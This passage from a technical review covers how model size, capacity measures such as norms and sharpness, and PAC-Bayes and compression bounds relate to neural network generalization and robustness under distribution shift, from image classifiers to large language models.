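| Pretrained | Natural | 61.6% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

Larger networks did worse when trained from scratch. With pretraining, size helped on the natural shifts, but only up to ResNet-50. On the controlled shifts, pretraining improved a ResNet-18 by 19 points, far more than any change in size did. These results are averages over many shifts, so they don't isolate worst-group error.

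### Balancing the classes

Even with pretrained networks, the effect of size depends on how researchers balance the data. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, 2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They balanced only the classes, such as blond and not blond, which doesn't require knowing which images are exceptions.

With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains were as high as 12 points among models that fit their training data exactly and 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. The drop was largest on CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not, where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a spurious cue.

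The suitable class-balancing method depends on the dataset. Discarding images from the larger class worked well on CelebA, where the rare blond men belong to the smaller class and so remain in the data. On Waterbirds it removed more than two thirds of the landbirds, including many of the few on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. Showing the smaller class more often keeps all the data, but on CelebA and CivilComments worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfit the few exceptions they saw repeatedly.

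They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, larger networks now helped much more. On CelebA, balancing improved worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the effect of size.

### Size controls for generative classifiers

A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label from the image. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new image is most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on several shifted datasets, with all models trained from scratch. Their generative image model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, so they checked whether size could explain the difference.

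| Dataset | Measure of accuracy | Discriminative | Generative | Effect of a larger discriminative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% | No gain |
| Camelyon17 (lymph nodes) | New hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% | No gain |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 35.8% | Gain from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 only |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 53.3% | 61.4% | Not varied |

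For the three image datasets, they trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, each with several learning rates and amounts of weight decay. The largest has about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth of the generative model's 395 million. The experiment is therefore good evidence that moderately larger ResNets don't help much when trained from scratch, but it can't rule out an effect at the generative model's size.

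The CivilComments evidence is stronger because the discriminative model was the larger of the two, with 67 million parameters against 42 million. Li and colleagues also trained a discriminative and a generative classifier with the same architecture and size. The generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy (61.4 percent against 35.7 percent) but lower accuracy on ordinary test data (79.8 percent against 91.4 percent), so it had effective robustness.

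Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Once a discriminative model fits most examples by using the spurious cue, those examples have near-zero loss and little further influence on the weights. A generative model has to account for the whole input, so every example continues to influence the weights. On CivilComments, the gradients from majority examples soon vanished for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

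Making the generative models larger helped on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a small model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

### The same network trained 100 times

A network's error also depends on the random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of the training examples. Someone who trains a network once might get an unusually bad result, so it would be useful to know whether larger networks are more consistent. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs. They call consistency between runs "robustness," but they measured it on source data, so their results don't show how well networks cope with shifted data.

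These are their results for networks trained from scratch on two sets of small images. The range is the difference between the best and worst of the 100 runs, in percentage points.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 mean accuracy | CIFAR-10 range | CIFAR-100 mean accuracy | CIFAR-100 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 91.2% | 1.2 | 65.7% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 92.1% | 3.2 | 67.9% | 6.6 |
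| ResNet-110 | 1.73 million | 93.6% | 1.0 | 70.8% | 2.8 |
| ViT-S | 21.7 million | 78.2% | 1.3 | 49.9% | 1.9 |
| ViT-B | 85.8 million | 78.6% | 2.0 | 48.9% | 2.0 |

The middle ResNet varied the most on both datasets. Across all the image experiments, Coakley and Gundersen compared pairs of networks that differed in size but had the same training data and type of initialization. When both networks had the same architecture, the larger one had the smaller range in 12 of 26 pairs. Larger networks tended to have fewer extreme results, but the trend wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

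Coakley and Gundersen also trained models that forecast quantities such as road traffic and the weather. The smaller model had the lower spread across runs in 111 of 138 pairs, far more than chance would produce. But every pair compared two different architectures, and most of the effect came from the largest model, Autoformer, whose results varied a great deal, and the smallest, NLinear. The two mid-sized models each had the lower spread about equally often when compared with each other. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that model size has no systematic effect on consistency between runs.

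The lymph node images showed that results can be consistent on source data but vary on other data. Coakley and Gundersen leave the effect of seeds on shifted data to future work.

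## 2021 to 2026: capacity measures tested on shifted data

Networks with nearly the same source accuracy can perform very differently on shifted data, as they did on lymph node images from a new hospital. A capacity measure might distinguish between such networks. Theory also gave a reason to hope so, because the standard bound on shifted error depends on the capacity of the model class. From 2021 onward, researchers tested this bound and many of the older measures on thousands of networks.

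### The Ben-David bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the bound in 2007 and 2010 for classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to label another. As Vedantam and colleagues state it, every classifier $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d + \lambda,$$

where $\epsilon_S$ is the source error and $\epsilon_T$ is the target error, meaning the error on the shifted data. The divergence $d$ measures how differently the classifiers in $H$ can behave on the two kinds of data. The last term is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve:

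$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,[\epsilon_S(g) + \epsilon_T(g)].$$

The divergence has several versions. The 2010 version is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the two disagree on source data and how often they disagree on shifted data, up to a constant factor that varies between authors. The proof is short with this definition. Let $g$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$.

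1. On a shifted example, $h$ can be wrong only if $g$ is wrong or the two disagree. So $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(g)$ plus the share of shifted examples on which they disagree.
2. That share is at most $d$ higher than the share of source examples on which they disagree.
3. On a source example, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(g)$ of the time.

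Adding these up gives the bound.

Capacity enters through $H$. A larger class contains more pairs of classifiers, which can only raise the divergence $d$, and more candidates for $g$, which can only lower $\lambda$. In an invented example, two hospitals use different stains, half the tissue patches from each contain tumor, and cell shape always reveals the tumor.

| Classifiers in $H$ | Classifier in use | Source error | Divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound on target error |
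|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always tumor" and "never tumor" | Always tumor | 50% | 0% | 100% | 150% |
| The same two, plus one that uses cell shape | Cell shape | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same three, plus one that answers "tumor" only for the new hospital's stain | Cell shape | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The smallest class has no good classifier, so $\lambda$ is large. Adding the cell-shape classifier makes the bound perfect. Adding the stain classifier then makes it vacuous, because "never tumor" and the stain classifier agree on every source patch and disagree on every patch from the new hospital. The cell-shape classifier still labels every patch from both hospitals correctly, so the bound gets worse only because the class now includes a classifier that nobody would use. VC bounds have the same weakness on ordinary data.

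Capacity also matters when researchers estimate the divergence from a limited number of examples. For the simpler 2007 version, they train a classifier from $H$ to tell source inputs from shifted ones, and the better it does, the larger the estimated divergence. These estimates provably converge if $H$ has a finite VC dimension.

Vedantam and colleagues applied the bound to a deep network by treating the trained network's features as fixed. $H$ then contains only classifiers that take those features as inputs, so the parameter count of the whole network doesn't appear in the bound. A bigger network can change the bound only by computing different features.

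### The bound on 12,000 networks

Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks on rotated digits, on the VLCS photographs and on PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each dataset consists of several environments, such as different rotation angles. They trained networks on some environments and tested them on the others. For every choice of training environments, they tried 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, plus dropout for the larger networks.

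The bounds were often loose because the divergence was large. $\lambda$ was usually small, so a single classifier using the features could do well on both kinds of data. But the two kinds of data were also easy to tell apart, as in the last row of the hospital example, and networks still generalized.

One possible fix is to train the network to compute features that look alike for source and shifted images. This requires unlabeled shifted images during training, and Vedantam and colleagues point to earlier findings that it can raise $\lambda$. They conclude that a low divergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance after a shift.

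The bound was loose, and it ranked networks well only when it included $\lambda$, which can't be calculated without labels for the shifted data. Someone about to use a classifier at a new hospital would not have those labels, and so could use only the version without $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ included, the two versions of the bound that use the 2010 divergence had a Spearman's rho of about 0.50 with the target error. Without it, rho fell to 0.14 and 0.15. For the 2007 divergence, rho fell from 0.22 to 0.03.

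### Source error against path norm and sharpness

Vedantam and colleagues then compared the divergence with source error and a range of other measures, including path norm and sharpness. They also combined each measure with source error by fitting

$$\text{predicted target error} = a \times \text{source error} + b \times \text{measure}.$$

In one version, $a$ and $b$ were the same for all datasets and environments. In another, they fitted separate values for each setting. These are the values of rho with target error:

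| Measure | Alone | With source error, same $a$ and $b$ everywhere | With source error, separate $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Output entropy on shifted data | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Output entropy on source data | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Path norm | 0.39 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Divergence (2010 version) | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |
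| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |

Path norm helped somewhat to predict target error on its own, but not once source error was known. Networks with a lower path norm tended to have a lower source error, and those networks also tended to do better on shifted data. Vedantam and colleagues think this accounts for most of path norm's success as a predictor. Its correlation with target error varied a lot between datasets. Sharpness was a poor predictor on its own and added almost no predictive value beyond source error.

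Even these results favor the measures, because Vedantam and colleagues reported the measure with the highest correlation from each family. They also reversed the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with target error, so the 0.117 for sharpness doesn't establish that sharper networks did worse.

The divergence raised rho from 0.712 to 0.772 when each setting had its own weights, but lowered it to 0.336 when all settings shared the same weights. The right weight for the divergence must therefore differ a lot between settings. Finding it for a given setting requires networks whose target error there is already known, and someone with enough labels to measure that error could also measure the target error of each candidate directly.

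Only output entropy on shifted data did better than source error alone. Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one label. With two labels, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.06 for a 99–1 prediction. The advantage came entirely from the rotated digits, where rho was 0.853 for entropy and 0.744 for source error. On VLCS and PACS, rho was about 0.07 higher for source error.

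A likely reason is that each network has only one source error, so it can't predict that the same network will do better on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones. Entropy can, because the networks were more confident at 15 degrees. But measuring entropy requires images from the new conditions, as do the methods for estimating accuracy from unlabeled data.

The Jacobian norm measures how much the outputs change when the input image changes slightly. It also looked promising when combined with source error. Its rho was 0.83 on the rotated digits but close to zero on the other two datasets.

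These experiments did not test parameter count, since all the networks for the digits had 386,000 parameters and all those for the other two datasets had 25 million. Vedantam and colleagues regarded architecture as a secondary influence. That may be too dismissive, since Jeon and colleagues later found that their larger pretrained networks did better on natural shifts than their smallest one.

### Weight norms for image and language models

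In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested norms on a more varied collection of 3,222 models. Some classified images, while others predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews or decided whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each language model on a single domain, such as reviews of one type of product, and tested it on the others. The study used over 100 pairs of training and test domains.

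They needed measures that work without training data or gradients, which left only the spectral and Frobenius norms. Both norms' correlations with accuracy were close to zero or negative on every score, so they left the figures out of their results. Without the figures, readers can't tell which norm did worse or whether the results differed between images and text.

The experiment's scores included accuracy on source data, so the norms' problems didn't begin with the shift. Another measure did track differences between the models. Ng and colleagues' own neighborhood invariance method, which Yu and colleagues later tested, had an average Kendall's tau of 0.75 with image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data and 0.83 for one group of language models.

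The norms should even have had an advantage in some groups, because Ng and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones to create models with a wide range of accuracies. In earlier experiments, memorizing random labels had increased both weight size and test error, and norms predict generalization best when the two increase together.

### Three small networks on noisy images

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* repeated the large tests of 2019 and 2020 with shifted data. The researchers trained 12,975 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each was a three-layer convolutional network (SimpleCNN), a 32-layer ResNet or a Network in Network (NiN). They varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay and, for NiN only, the depth and width.

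They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test images, and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly changing images. They describe both tests as built from Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the Line* found that source accuracy poorly predicted how well CIFAR-10 models performed under random noise, so capacity measures could add more to predictions here than on most shifts.

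The researchers first calculated $\Psi$, the average tau among networks that differ in one setting. These are the results for NiN on corrupted images:

| Measure | $\Psi$ with generalization gap | $\Psi$ with shifted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.051 | −0.179 |
| Parameter norm | 0.041 | −0.199 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.189 | −0.125 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.044 | −0.172 |
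| Distance from initialization | −0.172 | −0.115 |
| Sharpness | −0.040 | 0.306 |
| One divided by the margin | 0.094 | 0.436 |

The product of Frobenius norms was the best of these predictors for the generalization gap, but it ranked networks backwards on the shifted gap. Sharpness was useless on clean images and much better on corrupted ones. (The study calls the product of Frobenius norms a "path norm," because it uses the sum of the layers' log norms as a substitute. The real path norm, which did well in 2019, remains untested here.)

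Deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller gaps on shifted data, again the opposite of what parameter count as a capacity measure would predict. Parameter count scored zero for SimpleCNN and the ResNet because their size never varied.

The results also depended on the architecture. For NiN, the margin had a $\Psi$ of 0.436, which means it ranked about 72 percent of pairs correctly. For SimpleCNN and the ResNet, its $\Psi$ was below 0.08, so it ranked fewer than 54 percent of pairs correctly. Sharpness had a $\Psi$ of 0.187 for the ResNet and 0.077 for SimpleCNN.

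Weight decay helps explain why the norms failed. When two NiN networks differed only in weight decay, the one with the smaller parameter norm had the smaller generalization gap in 65 percent of comparisons but the larger shifted gap in 66 percent. Since weight decay normally shrinks the weights, it seems to have narrowed the ordinary gap and widened the shifted one. The other two architectures showed the same reversal, although it was slight for SimpleCNN. This is the opposite of the earlier two-feature example, where the linear classifier with smaller weights was more robust to noise, so that example was evidently too simple a model of these networks.

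The researchers also calculated sign-errors, the share of pairs that a measure ranks wrongly when one setting changes. For NiN on corrupted images, many measures performed at or below chance when the learning rate changed. Several measures, including some based on sharpness, were much more reliable when weight decay changed. A good average could therefore mislead someone choosing a learning rate, as Dziugaite and colleagues had warned for ordinary test data.

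### Choosing one network

Rank correlations don't directly measure how good a choice someone would make with a capacity measure. The researchers therefore divided the networks into 26 sets, each with a single architecture and a single shifted test, and let each measure choose one network from every set. They scored the choice by its normalized regret:

$$\frac{\text{shifted gap of the chosen network} - \text{smallest shifted gap in the set}}{\text{largest shifted gap in the set} - \text{smallest shifted gap in the set}}.$$

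If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 60 points and the chosen network has a gap of 28, the regret is 8/40, or 0.2. The best choice scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

The main analysis included only the 9,682 networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. The researchers hadn't fixed this limit in advance, so they also reported results for all the networks. These are the averages:

| Basis for the choice | Regret, training loss at most 0.01 | Regret, all networks |
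|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from initialization | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| One divided by the margin | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| Parameter count | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| VC dimension (upper bound) | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.435 | 0.153 |
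| Parameter norm | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.753 | 0.590 |

(The input gradient norm measures how strongly the loss changes when the image changes slightly. The product of Frobenius norms has results for only 22 sets.)

Among the well-trained networks, choosing the one with the smallest weights was worse than choosing at random. Choosing by distance from initialization was worst, with nearly twice the regret of a random choice. But the best measure in the table was this distance multiplied by a form of sharpness measured by adding random noise to the weights. Plain sharpness is measured by moving the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

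The advantage of sharpness over clean validation accuracy is too small to rely on. The 95 percent interval for regret is 0.097 to 0.196 for sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they do not account for networks shared between sets. On corrupted images alone, sharpness and validation accuracy had almost equal regret, at 0.165 and 0.170. Most of the overall difference came from the sequences of perturbed images. Training loss, which requires no held-out data, had a regret of 0.180.

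The parameter count did slightly better than a random choice, but this isn't evidence that it predicts anything. The number of parameters differs between networks only in the eight NiN sets. In the other 18 of the 26 sets, all the networks have the same number, so the choice depended on how the researchers' code handled ties.

### Why the limit on training loss matters

Regret measures the shifted gap, not the shifted error, and the researchers warn that the network with the smallest gap need not be the most accurate. This is a serious problem when choosing among all 12,975 networks. A network that learned nothing would label about 10 percent of both training and corrupted images correctly, so its shifted gap would be zero and it would count as an excellent choice.

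The norms probably did so much better without the limit on training loss because networks that have barely trained tend to have both small weights and small gaps. Selecting for small weights therefore gives a low regret by picking bad networks. Validation accuracy tends to favor better networks, and its regret rose from 0.178 to 0.300 without the limit.

With the limit, the shifted gap is nearly equal to the shifted error. When a network mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the average training loss is at most 0.01, the network can mislabel at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4 percent, of the training images, so the shifted gap is within 1.4 points of the shifted error. The results with the limit are therefore the better guide to choosing an accurate network, although they don't cover networks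 that haven't fit their training data.

### Stronger corruption and related shifts

Clean validation accuracy was most useful when the corruption was mild. The benchmark grades corruption from 1 (mildest) to 5, and these are the regrets for corrupted images at each level:

| Basis for the choice | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
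| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.346 | 0.331 | 0.365 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.923 | 0.864 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Random choice | 0.335 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.508 |

At level 1, validation accuracy was as good as sharpness, but from level 3 onward its regret was at least twice that of sharpness. This result is tentative because there were only 4 to 10 sets at each level. It fits the idea that measures of sensitivity become more useful as the shifted images become less like the source images.

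If the best measure depends on the shift, one could choose it by testing several measures on a similar shift for which labels exist. The researchers tried this by picking the measure with the lowest regret on corrupted images and using it to choose networks for the perturbed sequences, which gave a regret of 0.196. Picking the measure by its results on clean images instead gave 0.159. In the other direction, from perturbed sequences to corrupted images, the corresponding regrets were 0.274 and 0.207. The differences are uncertain with only ten sets, but labeled results from one noisy dataset showed no sign of helping to pick a measure for another.

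All of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks and artificially degraded images. The researchers caution that the measures may rank differently with natural shifts, larger datasets, transformers or modern training methods.

### When sharper networks lose less accuracy

The same experiments also contain evidence against sharpness. The shifted gap is the sum of two parts:

shifted gap = generalization gap + drop from clean to shifted accuracy.

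A measure can predict the sum by predicting only one part, and for the ResNet that is what sharpness did. These are the values of tau across the ResNets on corrupted images:

| Measure | Generalization gap | Drop from clean to corrupted images | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.451 | −0.334 | 0.302 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 0.397 | −0.340 | 0.264 |
| Parameter norm | −0.145 | 0.215 | −0.075 |
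| Distance from initialization | −0.583 | 0.592 | −0.081 |

Sharper ResNets had larger generalization gaps but lost less accuracy when the images became noisy. Sharpness still predicted the shifted gap, which is the sum of these two quantities, because the first effect outweighed the second. Distance from initialization correlated strongly with both quantities, in opposite directions, and hardly at all with their sum. This distance can therefore appear to predict generalization well, badly or in reverse, depending on which of the three a study uses.

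A smaller drop doesn't make a network more accurate, and the sharper ResNets may have had less accuracy to lose. The negative correlation was also specific to the ResNet. Sharper NiN and SimpleCNN networks tended to lose more accuracy (tau = 0.298 and 0.235, respectively). Even for the ResNet, the correlation nearly disappeared among networks that differed in only one setting ($\Psi$ = −0.060). When only the learning rate changed, the sharper ResNet had the smaller drop in about three quarters of comparisons, but when only weight decay changed, it had the larger drop in about two thirds.

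## 2022 to 2026: tighter bounds and limits on what any bound can do

Although many capacity measures ranked networks poorly, researchers have made progress on proving upper bounds on a network's error. The successful bounds depend on how much information it takes to specify the trained network. This amount can be small compared with the training data, even for a network with billions of weights.

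### The PAC-Bayes bound

Before training, choose a probability distribution $P$ over all possible weights, called the prior. After training, choose a second distribution $Q$, usually centered on the trained weights. With $n$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\text{error}(Q) \le \text{training error}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

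Both errors are averages over networks with weights drawn from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is zero if they are the same. $P$ can't depend on the training examples, but $Q$ can depend on them in any way.

If $P$ and $Q$ treat the weights as independent normal variables, the divergence is a sum with one term for each weight. Suppose the prior for a weight has standard deviation $\lambda$, and $Q$ has standard deviation $s$ and a mean that differs by $m$. The weight then adds

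$$\log\frac{\lambda}{s} + \frac{s^2+m^2}{2\lambda^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

A weight that can take any value without harming the network can keep its prior distribution, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that has to stay within about 0.1 of a value one unit from the prior mean adds 2.3. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images, the square-root term at 95 percent confidence is about 15 percentage points if only 1,000 of the weights are constrained this way, and about 480 points if all of them are.

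The formula also shows why sharpness and distance from initialization appear in PAC-Bayes bounds. A network that tolerates large changes to its weights allows a larger $s$, and one whose weights stayed close to their initial values has a smaller $m$.

### The first informative bound for a large network

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this theorem to get an error bound below 100 percent for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then replaced each trained weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the distributions' centers and widths by running another 200,000 steps of gradient descent to minimize the bound itself. They centered the prior on the random initial weights.

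| Network | Parameters | Test error | Test error, weights drawn from $Q$ | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 hidden layers of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous |

The divergence for the first network was 5,144. The formula above gives a bound of about 24.5 percent for that value, but Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version of the theorem and got 16 percent. Guessing has an error of 50 percent on this task, so that bound proves that the network learned something that carries over to new digits.

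The bound is still about five times the actual error, and it applies to the randomized network instead of the original one. It also gets worse as the networks grow. Dziugaite and Roy trained six networks on the true labels. The bound incorrectly ranks 10 of the 13 pairs with different test errors. The test errors in these pairs differ by at most half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence about ranking.

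### Counting bits instead of weights

A simpler bound covers a single network without any randomness. The union bound in VC theory's simplest argument divides the permitted probability of failure, $\delta$, equally among all candidates. One can also divide it unequally and give each classifier $h$ a share $P(h)\,\delta$, as long as the shares are fixed in advance and add up to at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

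$$\text{generalization gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A natural choice is to favor classifiers with short descriptions. If a computer file of $b$ bits is enough to reconstruct $h$, set $P(h) = 2^{-b}$. These shares add up to at most 1 if no file is the beginning of another. With 50,000 training examples and 95 percent confidence, the limits on the gap are:

| Length of description | Limit on the generalization gap |
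|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 points |
| 100,000 bits | 83 points |
| 32 million bits (a million weights at 32 bits each) | 1,489 points |

The number of weights no longer matters if the network compresses well. With 100 times as much data, each bound would be a tenth as large.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks compressible by training only a few thousand numbers. Each number moves many of the network's weights at once in a fixed random direction. A random seed regenerates the directions and the initial weights, so the compressed file stores only the seed and the trained numbers. For CIFAR-10 they used 3,500 numbers and rounded each to one of seven values, so storing them takes at most 9,800 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

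These are their upper bounds on the error:

| Dataset | Best earlier bound | Compression bound | Compression bound after pretraining on other images | Bound with a prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
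| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column look best, but they explain the least about generalization. To get them, the researchers trained a network on part of the data, used it as the prior, and calculated the bound on the remaining examples. The results were best when they didn't train the network any further, so it had already learned everything before the bound applied. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this amounts to measuring the error on a validation set.

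The ImageNet result shows that a small compressed file isn't enough for a tight bound, because the compressed network must also have low training error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) considered a network with 90 percent training accuracy and 70 percent test accuracy, and noted that compressing it to 30 kilobytes would give a sharp bound. By the formula above, that bound would be about 36 percent, close to the true error of 30 percent. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to 46 kilobytes, which limits the gap between training and test error to about 32 points. Their bound was still about 94 percent, so the compressed network must have mislabeled most of its training images.

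Zhang and Louis raise the same objection on smaller datasets. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and rose toward its test error as the training set grew, whereas ordinary networks have almost no training error. They argue that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression. They also found that the complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This second objection seems weaker because they fixed the number of trained values within each comparison. When Lotfi and colleagues chose that number to give the best bound, the compressed file grew from 0.4 kilobytes for MNIST to 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 4.1 for CIFAR-100.

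### Simple solutions in a large class

Compression bounds suggest an answer to the puzzle of random labels. Storing 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all is a description of the labels, so for nearly every random labeling, the network's file has to be about that long. The formula then allows a gap of 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it should be. Lotfi and colleagues' best model described all the true labels in 8.6 kilobytes, or about 70,000 bits.

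They conclude that generalization doesn't require a small class of classifiers. The class can include networks that memorize anything, provided that the prior favors simple classifiers and a simple one fits the data. The bound for a classifier with a 10,000-bit description doesn't depend on how many complicated classifiers the architecture can express. VC dimension doesn't reflect this because it doesn't distinguish simple classifiers from complicated ones.

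The same approach explains some differences that parameter counts can't. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 parameters each. The convolutional network was more compressible on CIFAR-10 and had the better bound. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pixels of the images, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters rely on. They also got similar bounds with and without the randomness of small batches (11.6 and 11.2 percent on MNIST), which shows that these guarantees don't require it.

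But the argument doesn't explain why ordinary training finds simple solutions, since training could change these networks' weights in only a few thousand directions. The bounds were also tighter for smaller networks. Larger networks compressed by a greater factor, but their compressed files were still slightly bigger, and the best bound on CIFAR-10 came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks tend to generalize better in practice, and suspect that a better compression method would reverse the result.

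### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave that token. The theorems above require a loss with an upper limit, and this loss has none. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform random guessing. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss then can't exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits.

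One group of researchers trained compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web pages. They counted each document as one example in the sample size $n$, because tokens in the same document are not independent. The resulting bound was better than random guessing, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 wrote better text, but its bound was vacuous, at 70.76 bits per token.

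*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens, rather than documents, as data points, using an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so the models needed much less compression. Rounding the weights of existing models compressed them enough, even for LLaMA 2, a family from Meta with up to 70 billion parameters.

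| Examples | Model | Parameters | Bound on bits per token | Bound on share of tokens guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | GPT-2 | 124 million | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| Documents | GPT-2 | 849 million | 12.01 | 96.5% |
| Tokens | GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| Tokens | GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| Tokens | LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Tokens | LLaMA 2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

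(Guessing at random costs 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2 and 14.97 for LLaMA 2.)

The 2023 paper concludes that larger models have better generalization bounds, but the evidence is weak because the loss bound improved by only about 1 percent and the error bound didn't improve at all. In the 2024 results, larger models had clearly worse bounds. At two bits per weight, the smaller LLaMA 2 takes about 14 billion bits and the larger one about 140 billion. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the formula adds roughly 6 points to the smaller model's error and 20 points to the larger one's. Subtracting these from the bounds leaves training errors of about 41 and 38 percent, so the larger model had a worse bound even though it predicted the training text better. Whether a bound improves with size therefore depends on how the compression method treats the extra weights.

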